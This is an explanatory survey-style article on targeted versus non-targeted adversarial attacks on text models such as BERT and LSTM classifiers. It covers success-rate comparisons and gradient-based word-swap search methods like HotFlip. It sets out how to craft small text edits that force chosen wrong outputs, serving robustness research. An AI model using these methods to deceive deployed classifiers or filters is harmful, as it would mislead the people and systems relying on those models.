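# Targeted and non-targeted adversarial attacks on text models

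## What targeted and non-targeted attacks are

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Research on these attacks grew rapidly in image recognition after Szegedy and colleagues made neural networks mislabel pictures by altering them too slightly for people to notice. It has since spread to systems that take text, such as news classifiers, translators and question-answering systems. Researchers often group malware detectors with these systems because both read discrete symbols, which an attacker can swap or insert but cannot change by tiny amounts.

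A non-targeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the output is the particular wrong one that the attacker chose in advance. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the difference with face recognition. Someone who wants to avoid identification needs the system to return any name other than their own, but someone who wants to pass as an authorised user needs it to return that user's name. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023), which presents a word-changing attack on text classifiers, calls targeted attacks more harmful because they give the attacker this added control.

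Targeted attacks on text are also reputed to be harder than non-targeted ones. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018; journal version 2019) gives as a reason that they typically require access to the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a target, as access and as a small change.

The word "targeted" has changed meaning. *Security Matters* (2018) explains that in an older taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues, a targeted attack aimed at a particular input, such as one specific email the attacker wanted to get past a filter. In current usage, the target is an output.

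### The two goals

Let f be the model, x the original input and l its correct label, and suppose that the model starts out right, so that f(x) = l. Let d(x, x′) be some measure of how far the changed input x′ lies from x, and let ε be the edit budget, the largest number or size of changes that the attacker may make. The goals are then:

Non-targeted: find x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ l.

Targeted: choose a label l′ ≠ l, then find x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) = l′.

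Belinkov and Glass instead write the problem as a minimisation, where the attacker looks for the x′ closest to x such that f(x′) = l′ and l′ differs from l. This formula can describe both kinds of attack, because a targeted attacker chooses l′ before the search begins, while a non-targeted attacker accepts whichever wrong label requires the smallest change to x.

Neither line includes a further condition, meaning preservation, which requires the changed text to have the same correct output as the original. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) express this condition in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* using an ideal classifier, which would give x′ the same label as x. Without this condition, an attacker could replace a story about an election with a football report and claim success when the classifier labels it Sports, even though that label is correct.

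A classifier that sorts news stories into four classes might give a story about a foreign election probabilities of 0.55 for World, 0.30 for Business, 0.12 for Sci/Tech and 0.03 for Sports, and so correctly output World. An attacker then swaps one word, and the probabilities change to 0.48 for Business and 0.40 for World, with the remaining 0.12 split between the other two classes. The output is now Business, so the edit succeeds as a non-targeted attack. It also succeeds as a targeted attack if the target was Business, but if the target was Sports it fails by a wide margin, because the probability of Sports is at most 0.12.

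Some goals lie between targeted and non-targeted. *Security Matters* describes one from work on images, where the attacker tries to push the correct label out of the model's k highest-ranked answers. With k = 2, the edit above fails because World is still in second place.

Attack algorithms usually pursue either goal through a loss, a number that is small when the model gives a stated output high probability. In the standard methods, which Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a non-targeted attack raises the loss on the correct label and a targeted attack lowers the loss on the chosen one. Suppose that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the label's probability, and that the remaining 0.12 in the news example splits into 0.09 for Sci/Tech and 0.03 for Sports. The edit then raises the loss on World from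 0.60 to 0.92, which helps a non-targeted attacker. The loss on Sports stays at 3.51, so the edit doesn't help an attacker whose target is Sports.

With only two classes, targeted and non-targeted attacks are the same. If the labels are positive and negative, and l is positive, then f(x′) ≠ l means that f(x′) is negative. The two recipes are also equivalent, because the two probabilities add up to 1, so any edit that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. In the news example, suppose we merge the last three classes into one, "not World". The edit then moves the probabilities from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.40 and 0.60, and it succeeds as either kind of attack. Yuan and colleagues and Roth and colleagues both state this equivalence. An experiment on a two-class task therefore cannot show whether targeted attacks are harder.

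Targeted and non-targeted attacks are harder to define when a model outputs more than a label. A translation system can produce an enormous number of different sentences, and an attacker seldom cares about every word. Roth and colleagues found no standard set of goals for attacks on such systems. They call an attack non-targeted if it simply degrades the output by some quality measure, and targeted if it aims at a specific change, such as making a chosen word appear anywhere in the translation, replacing one given word with another, or altering every word of the original output. A probing function, which is a yes-or-no test on the output, is a convenient way to make such a goal exact. For example, it can test whether the translation contains a chosen word, and the attack succeeds if it does. These targets vary greatly in strictness. Roth and colleagues also call an attack targeted if it changes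 one particular output word to any other word, although that attacker accepts almost any result in that position.

### Levels of access

Attacks differ in the attacker's access to the model as well as in the attacker's goal. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. With black-box access, the attacker does not know the parameters and can at most send inputs and read outputs. A score-based black-box attack uses the model's probabilities or scores, a hard-label attack uses only the final label or output, and some black-box attackers cannot query the model at all.

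Suppose that an attacker tries an edit on the news story and World falls from 0.55 to 0.52, too little to change the output. What the attacker can learn at that point depends on the access:

| Access | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and parameters | The new probabilities and, from the gradient, an estimate of what every other edit would do |
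| Score-based | Queries that return probabilities | World lost 0.03, and which classes gained it |
| Hard-label | Queries that return the label | The output is still World |
| No queries | Nothing from the model | Nothing |

An attacker who can't query the target model can make changes that tend to cause errors in models in general, such as adding typing errors. The attacker can also build or borrow a substitute model, attack it with full access to its parameters, and hope for transfer, which is when an adversarial example succeeds on a model it was not made for.

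Authors distinguish white-box from black-box attacks in different ways. Yuan and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues require only some of this knowledge. Belinkov and Glass consider only whether the attacker has access to the model's parameters, so their black-box group includes both attackers who add spelling mistakes without consulting the model and attackers who read a probability from it after every edit.

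Any of the four levels of access can go with either goal, and the same search procedure often serves for both. *Frauds Bargain Attack* made its non-targeted method targeted by redefining a single term, and it reports better success rates on the Emotion dataset than the attacks it compared. Roth and colleagues call conversion between the goals "usually straightforward" for classifiers with several classes, but they are referring to how the attack is formulated, and the converted attack may still fail more often. A fair comparison of the two goals has to hold access fixed. If a targeted attack with access to parameters beats a non-targeted attack with access only to labels, the result may be due to the parameters.

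### Why text is different from images

An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can raise the brightness of every pixel by an amount no viewer will notice and measure the total change with ordinary geometry. An attacker can do neither with text, which consists of symbols from a fixed list. The smallest possible edit replaces, inserts or deletes one symbol, and the reader can see the change.

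Belinkov and Glass name two problems that follow from this discreteness. One is that gradients are harder to use when searching for an attack. A gradient gives the direction for a small change to the input, but there are no intermediate words between "film" and "movie". Most neural models first turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and an attacker can use the gradient to change those numbers. The new numbers usually don't match any real word, so the attacker has to use the nearest one, whose effect may differ from the one estimated from the gradient.

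The other problem is how to measure the distance between two texts. Zhang and colleagues list many measures that researchers have tried, including the number of edited characters, the number of changed words, the similarity of embeddings, and the Jaccard coefficient (the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of different words across both). None of them tracks meaning reliably. "The minister did not resign" and "The minister did resign" share four of five words, a Jaccard coefficient of 0.8, but have opposite meanings. "The minister stayed in office" means nearly the same as the first sentence but shares only two of eight words with it, a coefficient of 0.25. An edit budget based on this measure would allow the contradiction and exclude the paraphrase. Embeddings have a similar flaw because words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. Roth and colleagues give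 "east" and "west" as neighbours.

Readers can generally see edits to a text, but some are hard to spot. Some attackers replace characters with lookalikes, such as a capital I with a small l, or "cl" with "d". Roth and colleagues say such swaps are either almost indistinguishable or very obvious, depending on the font and the replacement chosen. A spelling checker may catch them even when a reader does not.

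Researchers have therefore replaced invisibility with other requirements. Roth and colleagues mention two common ones, that the text should keep its meaning and that it should not look suspicious to a reader. Their running example comes from an attack on an English-to-German translation system. The attacker changed "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help about the heat, and the German output then contained "22°C", a mild temperature. The edited sentence looks normal, but under a strict reading of meaning preservation it is still not allowed, because the edit changes the stated temperature.

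Every success rate depends on how strictly the author applies such rules. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the documentation of a widely used software library, defines the attack success rate as the percentage of attempts that produce a successful adversarial example, and the library leaves out inputs that the model already gets wrong. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that the leading attacks had no shared definition of a successful example, which made them hard to compare, and proposed four linguistic constraints to supply one. Until authors adopt common constraints, readers cannot tell which goal is harder by comparing a targeted attack's 60% success rate in one paper with a non-targeted attack's 90% in another, since the second attacker may have had looser rules.

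### The claim that targeted attacks need the parameters

Belinkov and Glass write that targeted attacks are harder to generate because they "typically require knowledge of model parameters", and that this might explain why most adversarial examples in language processing were non-targeted. They name two exceptions, black-box attacks on malware detectors and one on machine translation.

The passage claims that a targeted attack is harder than a non-targeted one when the attacker has the same access, and that a targeted attack needs white-box access. The survey offers the second claim as the reason for the first, but the first can be true without it. An attacker who sees only output probabilities might achieve both goals but need more queries or edits for the targeted one. Comparing the two goals under the same access would test the first claim, and comparing targeted attacks under different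 levels of access would test the second.

The first claim follows partly from logic. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful non-targeted attack, so the targeted goal is never easier for an attacker who searches perfectly with the same access and budget. Yuan and colleagues similarly reason that a non-targeted attack has more options for redirecting the output, an explanation that does not involve parameters. Experiments are needed to measure how large the gap in difficulty is.

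One experiment held the attacker's access fixed, though in an unusual setting. *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (2021) used TextFooler, a score-based attack that replaces words, on genre classifiers, and described the targeted version as "considerably harder" than the non-targeted one. The targeted attack started with texts that the classifier had mislabelled, which TextAttack would not attack, and looked for replacements that would restore the true genre. It succeeded on 34% to 37% of the English texts and 57% to 59% of the Russian ones, depending on the settings. These results lend the first claim some support, but they do not measure how hard it is to move a correctly labelled text to a chosen wrong label.

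For the second claim Belinkov and Glass point to a supplementary table, SM3, in which they sort 22 attacks by access and goal. Counting its rows gives this:

| | At least partly targeted | Non-targeted only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Black-box | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 5 | 17 | 22 |

Four of the five targeted attacks had the parameters, which fits the claim. The numbers are small, however. If the five targeted entries had fallen among the 22 rows at random, four or more would have landed on white-box rows about one time in ten. One of the four, an attack on an image-captioning system, changed pixels, so its input was not text at all. The single black-box entry is the translation attack that the survey names as an exception. (The companion website, *Analysis Methods in Neural NLP*, later added two rows, which the count leaves out.)

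A second tally, by Zhang and colleagues, shows a similar pattern. They mark four of their 13 white-box entries as targeted, five as non-targeted and four as "binary", their label for two-class tasks, where targeted and non-targeted attacks are the same. They mark none of their 15 black-box entries as targeted. The two surveys cover many of the same papers, so their tallies are hardly independent, and the surveys sometimes disagree. For example, Zhang and colleagues classify the black-box translation attack as non-targeted. They also use "binary" only for white-box attacks. In their black-box list, they simply put "no" for an attack on malware detection and for another that its inventors tested only on sentiment analysis.

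Both tallies count only published attacks, so they don't show whether anyone tried a black-box targeted attack and failed. Lack of access to the model's parameters also can't explain the whole pattern, because researchers had the parameters for six of the 17 non-targeted attacks in the survey's table.

A rival explanation is that many text benchmarks of the time had only two classes. Sentiment analysis usually meant sorting reviews into positive and negative, and spam filtering and malware detection are also two-way decisions. There is no reason to name a target on such tasks because it is already implied. *Security Matters* makes this point about intrusion detection and adds that naming a target becomes valuable when there are many classes, as in image recognition, where there may be thousands. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) asserts that only one earlier paper, by Liang and colleagues,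 had shown adversarial examples for text classifiers with more than two classes. It reports targeted attacks that moved documents about politics into five other classes with an average success rate of 75%.

That claim is too strong. Zhang and colleagues record several earlier attacks on multi-class data, including DeepWordBug, which was tested on a news collection and on a collection of encyclopedia entries with 14 categories. The survey's table also limits how much the number of classes can explain. Eight of its 17 non-targeted attacks cover sentiment analysis, but only two are limited to tasks that usually have two classes. Seven others concern translation, spelling correction, reading comprehension, captioning or dialogue, where an attacker could have chosen from many wrong outputs.

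Neither explanation fits HotFlip, an attack that changes single characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues had full access to the model's parameters, and one of their test sets was AG's News, which has the four classes in the example above. They could have chosen Sports as the target, but both surveys list the attack as non-targeted. The most likely reason is that in much of this work, researchers wanted to find out how easily models break. To learn whether typing errors ruin a translation, for example, they don't need to cause a particular wrong translation.

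## Why a chosen wrong answer is harder to reach than any wrong answer

Under the same rules and with a perfect search, a targeted attack is necessarily at least as hard as a non-targeted one. How much harder it is, if at all, depends on the target, the number of classes and the edits the rules allow.

### The basic inequality

Take a text x with the correct label l. Let cost(l′) be the size of the smallest allowed change that makes the model output the wrong label l′, and let cost(any) be the size of the smallest allowed change that makes it output any wrong label. If no allowed change produces a label, its cost is infinite. Then:

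cost(any) = the minimum of cost(l′) over all l′ ≠ l

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful non-targeted one, so getting some wrong label is never harder than getting a chosen one. The easiest non-targeted attack also makes the model output a particular wrong label, perhaps Business, so targeting Business is no harder than causing any error at all. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a study of image classifiers, make the same point when they describe a non-targeted attack as a faster, often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the result closest to the original image.

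Under a fixed edit budget, a non-targeted attack succeeds on every text for which at least one wrong label is reachable, so its success rate is at least as high as that of a targeted attack on the same texts. With K classes, each of those texts has at least one reachable target among the K − 1 wrong labels, so an attacker who picks targets at random succeeds at least 1/(K − 1) times as often as a non-targeted attacker. If a non-targeted attack succeeds on 90% of texts in a four-class task, the rate for random targets must be between 30% and 90%. With two classes, the targeted and non-targeted rates are equal because there is only one wrong label.

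Results from real experiments can break these limits because attackers don't search perfectly, and because researchers sometimes allow the two attacks different edits or test them on different texts. Texts that the model already mislabels also cause a problem. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest target requires no change for the other 20% of inputs.

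This may explain a result in *T3*. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) tested TextFooler on BERT, a pretrained language model that they had fine-tuned to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. They let TextFooler edit only a sentence placed in front of each review. It succeeded in 31.8% of non-targeted attacks but only 4.2% of targeted ones. However, BERT got 29.7% of the reviews wrong before any attack, and Wang and colleagues counted any wrong rating as a non-targeted success. Most of the 31.8% may therefore be errors that TextFooler did not cause.

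### Distances to the other classes

A linear classifier shows where the differences in cost come from. It gives each class k a score s_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, where x is the input as a list of numbers, w_k is a list of weights and b_k is a constant, and it outputs the class with the highest score. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, calculate how far x is from the boundary where class k draws level with the correct class l:

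distance to k = (s_l(x) − s_k(x)) / ‖w_l − w_k‖

The numerator is the correct class's lead over k, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a change to the input can shrink that lead. Roth and colleagues describe a non-targeted attack as moving the input towards the nearest boundary and a targeted attack as moving it towards a specific one. The targeted attacker may also have to move the input beyond that boundary, because a third class can overtake both the correct class and k on the way.

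The nearest class can have a lower score than the runner-up. Suppose World scores 1.0 more than Business and 2.0 more than Sci/Tech, and the attacker can shrink these gaps at rates of 0.5 and 2.0 per unit of change. The distances are 2.0 to Business and 1.0 to Sci/Tech, so Sci/Tech is nearer despite its lower score. Neural networks are not linear, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current input, steps towards the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes.

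An attacker on text has to count whole edits instead. Suppose that a classifier correctly labels a story World, with leads of 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0 points over the other three classes, and that each word substitution closes 0.6 points of the lead over whichever class the attacker is aiming for. Rounding up to whole substitutions gives:

| Target | World's lead | Substitutions needed | Possible with a budget of 4? |
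|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 2 | Yes |
| Sci/Tech | 2.0 | 4 | Yes |
| Sports | 4.0 | 7 | No |

A non-targeted attacker needs only two substitutions, the smallest number required for any of the three wrong labels. Whether an experiment shows this difference depends on its substitution budget. With a budget of four, the non-targeted attack succeeds but an attack targeting Sports fails. The success rates are the same with a budget of one, which is too small to produce any wrong label, and with a budget of seven, which is enough to produce all of them.

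Assuming a constant 0.6 points per substitution overstates the attacker's progress, because an attacker would normally use the most effective substitutions first. Suppose instead that the first substitution closes 0.6 points and each later one closes 20% less than the one before. Reaching Business still takes two substitutions, and reaching Sci/Tech now takes five. Even an endless series would close no more than 3.0 points, so no number of substitutions would be enough to reach Sports.

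### How the choice of target affects the result

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three ways of choosing a target. In the average case, the attacker draws it at random from the wrong labels. In the best case, the attacker tries every wrong label and reports the easiest to reach, and in the worst case, the hardest. The best case is the same as a non-targeted attack if the search is perfect. In the example above, the attack needs two substitutions in the best case, seven in the worst and 4.3 on average.

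In a test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, which have ten classes, with full access to the model, the most effective version of the attack succeeded every time. The average distance between the original and the altered image was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 in the average case and 6.03 for the hardest. The hardest target thus needed about three times as much change as the easiest, which a comparison of success rates would not have shown.

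A weaker version of the attack, which measured progress from the model's output probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them, succeeded on 80% of images in the best case, 44% in the average case and 18% in the worst. The average distance also fell, from 4.55 in the best case to 2.93 in the worst, because Carlini and Wagner averaged only over successful attacks, and the few successes against hard targets were on images that needed little change.

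The success rate of a targeted attack on text also depends on which wrong answer is chosen. In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers trained on AG's News and reported a separate success rate for each target. They ran PWWS, an existing score-based attack that replaces words with synonyms, against a network that reads text character by character. It succeeded on 33% of texts when the target was World, 37% for Sports, 47% for Business and 82% for Sci/Tech. Reporting only one of these numbers as the "targeted success rate" could make the same attack look weak or strong.

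No class is the hardest target for every model. When Yang and colleagues ran PWWS on a network that reads whole words, World became the easiest target, at 87%. The attack in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) also easily turned Sports and Sci/Tech stories from AG's News into World stories, but had difficulty turning World stories into either of those classes. The difficulty of turning one class into another therefore depends on the direction as well as the pair.

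Such skewed predictions make some targeted attacks almost as easy as non-targeted ones. If a classifier's errors are mostly predictions of World, a non-targeted attack would usually produce that label anyway, so World is an easier target than Sports.

More classes tend to widen the gap between targeted and non-targeted success rates because they give the non-targeted attacker more chances. Suppose an attack can reach each wrong label within its limits for 30% of texts, independently of the other labels. A non-targeted attack then succeeds on 30% of texts with two classes, 66% with four and 97% with eleven, while an attack on a random target stays at 30%. Real labels are not independent, since a text the model is unsure about may be close to several classes. The number of classes alone therefore does not predict the gap.

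### How meaning preservation limits the attacker

The rules on allowed edits restrict targeted attacks more than non-targeted ones. Adding the names of football clubs might be the most effective way to push an election story towards Sports, but the attacker must preserve the story's meaning and so is limited to near-synonyms, small misspellings and similar edits. These may be enough to move a story from World to a neighbouring class, but the story may not contain enough replaceable words to reach a distant one.

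*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence for this because it varies the allowed substitutes while keeping the search method and the attacker's access to the model fixed. The attack is white-box and can replace words with typing errors, synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, or words that BERT represents similarly in the same context. The table shows success rates against BERT on Yelp, which has five star ratings, and on SNLI, a three-class task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

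| Allowed substitutes | Yelp, non-targeted | Yelp, targeted | SNLI, non-targeted | SNLI, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 42.4% | 9.3% | 21.2% | 10.2% |
| Dictionary synonyms | 84.6% | 69.3% | 53.8% | 23.2% |
| Similar words in context | 91.3% | 79.7% | 90.2% | 69.7% |
| All three | 97.6% | 93.8% | 92.6% | 72.6% |

On Yelp, allowing only typing errors instead of all three kinds of substitute cuts non-targeted success by more than half and targeted success by about nine-tenths. The results on SNLI are similar, though less extreme. Even the full set averages only about 12 substitutes per word. Another method, BERT-ATTACK, considers 48, but Wang and colleagues observed that it sometimes replaces a word with its opposite. Such a method can reach more targets partly because it breaks the rule that substitutes must preserve meaning.

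In a test of SemAttack, annotators read 50 original and 50 altered Yelp reviews and chose between the true rating and the attacker's target. They chose correctly for 95.6% of the originals and 93.9% of the altered reviews, so the edits mostly left the true rating clear to human readers. In one complaint about sales staff, changing "experienced" to "skilled" moved BERT's prediction from one star to five. A single synonym is therefore sometimes enough to reach a distant class, although distant classes are usually harder to reach.

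### Experiments that test both goals

Comparisons across different attacks have given mixed results. The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) found that some non-targeted attacks outperformed targeted ones, but that targeted attacks performed better on average. Running the same attack on the same classifier, once for each goal, removes many of the differences that could produce such a result.

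The next table does this for three attacks. SemAttack and T3 are white-box. BU-SPOF, which Yang and colleagues propose, is score-based and replaces single words or two-word phrases. Its targeted results are ranges because they cover all four targets. The LSTM classifiers are neural networks that process a text in sequence.

| Attack | Dataset and number of classes | Classifier | Non-targeted success | Targeted success | Amount changed, non-targeted and targeted |
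|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAttack | Yelp, 5 | BERT | 97.6% | 93.8% | 4.3% and 10.2% of words |
| SemAttack | Yelp, 5 | LSTM | 88.1% | 84.0% | 19.2% and 29.2% of words |
| SemAttack | SNLI, 3 | BERT | 92.6% | 72.6% | 15.6% and 20.0% of words |
| SemAttack | SNLI, 3 | LSTM | 86.2% | 68.5% | 39.0% and 36.9% of words |
| SemAttack | THUNews (Chinese news), 14 | BERT | 99.0% | 92.1% | 15.1% and 26.3% of characters |
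| SemAttack | Wechat Finance (Chinese), 11 | BERT | 98.7% | 98.0% | 4.6% and 8.7% of characters |
| T3 | Yelp, 5 | BERT | 99.3% | 99.0% | One added sentence |
| T3 | Yelp, 5 | LSTM | 96.7% | 95.6% | One added sentence |
| BU-SPOF | AG's News, 4 | Word-based network | 93.4% | 91.1–95.6% | 4.2 and 3.6–5.5 words |
| BU-SPOF | AG's News, 4 | LSTM | 89.1% | 88.8–91.3% | 5.7 and 4.6–5.4 words |
| BU-SPOF | AG's News, 4 | Character-based network | 91.5% | 66.0–96.1% | 3.6 and 2.8–9.1 words |

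BU-SPOF could make up to 20 replacements per text, a loose limit for news items that average 38 words. SemAttack's search instead penalises large changes, so the amount changed is as informative as the success rate. On Yelp, Wang and colleagues chose the opposite end of the rating scale as the target, which is probably harder to reach than a neighbouring rating. SemAttack still succeeded on 93.8% of reviews against BERT, so the extra difficulty showed mostly in the number of words it changed, which was more than twice as many as without a target.

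The number of classes predicts these gaps poorly. SNLI has the fewest classes and the largest gaps for SemAttack, while Wechat Finance has 11 classes and a gap of less than one percentage point. The choice of target is a likely reason. For the two Chinese datasets, Wang and colleagues used the target that gave the highest success rate ("technology news" for THUNews and "Bank" for Wechat Finance), so these results are closer to Carlini and Wagner's best case than to their average case.

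For the LSTM trained on SNLI, the targeted attack appears to change slightly fewer words than the non-targeted one. This may be because the average covers only successful attacks, as in the digit experiment. Wang and colleagues leave the amount changed blank where every targeted attempt failed, which suggests that they averaged this way.

T3 shows almost no gap, but it also works under looser rules. It leaves the original review unchanged and adds a sentence, where the attacker can write whatever shifts the prediction. Human readers rated 95% of the original reviews correctly, but 82% of those with an added sentence. When the attack also had to keep the sentence's grammatical structure closer to that of normal text, its targeted success against the LSTM fell by about 20%.

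Six of BU-SPOF's 12 targeted success rates are higher than the non-targeted rate against the same classifier. The inequality rules this out under equal conditions and perfect search, but Yang and colleagues used different texts and allowed different edits for the two attacks. An attack targeting World has to leave out stories that already belong to that class. Both versions can replace a name with another of the same type, but the targeted version uses the name most frequent in the target class. This helps the attack, but replacing one company's name with another's changes what the story says.

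A targeted search can also succeed where a non-targeted one fails. For each word, the non-targeted version of BU-SPOF keeps the substitute that most reduces the correct label's probability, while the targeted version keeps the one that most increases the target's. Suppose the correct label, World, has a probability of 0.55 and the target, Business, has 0.30. One substitute for a word changes these to 0.42 and 0.32, and another changes them to 0.45 and 0.46. The non-targeted search keeps the first because it lowers World further, but the output is still World. The targeted search keeps the second, which changes the output to Business and so meets the non-targeted goal too. SemAttack avoids this mistake by tracking the correct label's lead over the most likely wrong label.

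These comparisons date from 2019 to 2022, and newer attacks often measure only the non-targeted goal. *PivotAttack* (2026) counts any misclassification as a success. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) defines both goals but tests a non-targeted attack. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) includes classifiers that give a text several labels, and measures how many of the original labels disappear from the output. These measures don't show whether an attacker could have chosen the replacement label, so it remains uncertain how much harder targeted attacks are than non-targeted ones on newer classifiers.

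### What the inequality implies about access

The proof of the inequality uses only the labels that the model assigns and the edits that the rules allow, so it applies equally to an attacker who has the model's parameters and to one who sees only scores or labels. The smallest successful edit is the same for both, although access affects how close an attacker's search comes to it. So even though targeted attacks are harder, that doesn't show that they need the parameters.

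Some of the results above also show that access to a model's parameters is neither sufficient nor necessary for a targeted attack to succeed. Wang and colleagues adapted the white-box attack HotFlip to both goals on Wechat Finance. It succeeded on 95.2% of texts when any wrong answer counted, but on none when the wrong answer was chosen in advance. SemAttack reached 98.0% with the same access and target. BU-SPOF had no access to the parameters, and its lowest success rate for any target was 66%.

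## How access to model parameters helps a targeted attack

There are far more ways to edit a text than an attacker can try. Access to the model's parameters makes the search easier because the attacker can use the gradient to predict which edits will move the output towards the chosen label.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Take the election story again, with Sports as the target. The attacker runs the story through the model and computes the loss on Sports, which is 3.51 because Sports has a probability of only 0.03. A backward pass, the calculation that engineers also use to train neural networks, then gives the gradient of this loss at the embedding of every word in the story. If e_a is the embedding of a word a in the story, e_b is the embedding of a possible replacement b, and g is the gradient at that position, the estimated effect of the swap is:

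change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The difference e_b − e_a is the direction and length of the jump from word a to word b, and g is the slope of the loss at the starting point. The formula assumes the slope stays the same along the whole jump.

Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that the story contains the word "vote", with the embedding (0.2, 0.5). The gradient there is (−1.0, 0.4) for the loss on Sports and (0.4, 1.0) for the loss on World, the correct label. For the replacement "contest", the jump is (0.7, −0.2), so the estimated change in the loss on Sports is 0.7 × (−1.0) + (−0.2) × 0.4 = −0.78. The same calculation for two other words gives:

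| Replacement for "vote" | Embedding | Change in loss on Sports | Change in loss on World |
|---|---|---|---|
| ballot | (0.3, 0.6) | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| contest | (0.9, 0.3) | −0.78 | +0.08 |
| poll | (0.1, 0.7) | +0.18 | +0.16 |

The targeted attacker chooses "contest", which lowers the loss on Sports the most. If the estimate is right, the loss falls to 2.73 and the probability of Sports rises from 3% to about 6.5%. The attacker makes the swap and runs the new text through the model to see the real output. If the model does not yet predict Sports, the attacker computes a new gradient and chooses another swap.

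A non-targeted attacker would instead choose "poll", which would raise the loss on World the most but make Sports even less likely. Each step takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the model for either goal, although the targeted attacker may need more steps.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for attacks on text. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, and subtracts the derivative for the old character from the derivative for the new one. Multiplying such a list by the table of embeddings looks up one embedding, so this version gives the same answer as the formula above.

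### How much searching the gradient saves

In a 20-word text with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, each position has 29,999 possible replacements, which makes 599,980 single swaps. An attacker without access to the parameters has to query the model once per swap to learn its effect. At 100 queries a second, testing every swap to choose one edit would take about 100 minutes.

An attacker who has the parameters can get the gradient at all 20 positions from a single backward pass, then rank every swap by multiplication alone. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) describes a method that scores all its candidate swaps with one matrix multiplication, although it uses the swaps to stop models from learning from personal data. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found that scoring the whole vocabulary for one position took less computation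 than a single forward pass in every model they attacked.

The gradient saves more queries as the number of edits grows. The same text has about 171 billion possible pairs of swaps, so even an attacker who can send many queries would normally choose one swap at a time. Five edits would then take about 3 million queries if the attacker tested every swap at each step, but only five backward passes with the gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step in case the best first edit doesn't lead to a successful attack. This multiplies the number of queries or backward passes by the number of texts kept.

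"HotFlip: White-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classification" tests its attack on AG's News with a beam of ten texts, changing at most 10% of the characters. The attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. It did much better than random character changes, but a score-based attack would have been a stronger baseline.

In these non-targeted tests, changing "mood" to "mooP" turned one World story into Sci/Tech, while changing "opposition" to "oBposition" turned another into Business.

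### Moving an embedding to the nearest word

A year before HotFlip, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the gradient to choose replacement words in an attack on an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. For each word they attacked, they calculated whether raising or lowering each of the 128 numbers in its embedding would make the current label less likely. They then searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding differed from the original in the directions that most closely matched these.

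This made the LSTM misclassify all 2,000 training reviews, with an average of nine words changed in reviews of about 71 words. The task has only two classes, so the result can't distinguish targeted from non-targeted attacks. The replacements didn't have to fit the sentence, so "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

A simpler form of projection moves the embedding a short way against the gradient and then takes the nearest real word, but the attacker doesn't know beforehand which step length will work. In the "vote" example, a step of 0.1 times the gradient reaches (0.30, 0.46), where the nearest word is still "vote", so nothing changes. With 0.2 the nearest word is "ballot", which barely lowers the loss on Sports, and with 0.5 it is "contest". A long step may also end where the gradient no longer predicts the loss accurately.

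Wallace and colleagues tried this form of projection and found that it converged more slowly than the swap estimate, which scores only real words. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) still uses projection to attack transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT.

### Searching over probabilities of words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, choose the words only at the end of the search. Until then, each position in the text has a probability for every word in the vocabulary, for example 70% "vote" and 30% "contest", and the model receives the corresponding weighted average of the embeddings. Unlike words, these probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can adjust them with ordinary gradient methods. In the 20-word example, the attacker adjusts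 600,000 numbers together.

The model may react differently once the attacker replaces an average of several words with a real word. Guo and colleagues reduced this problem with the Gumbel-softmax method, which adds random noise and pulls each average towards a single word. They also added penalties for unnatural text and for changes in meaning. Finally, they sampled up to 100 texts from the probabilities and stopped at the first one the model got wrong.

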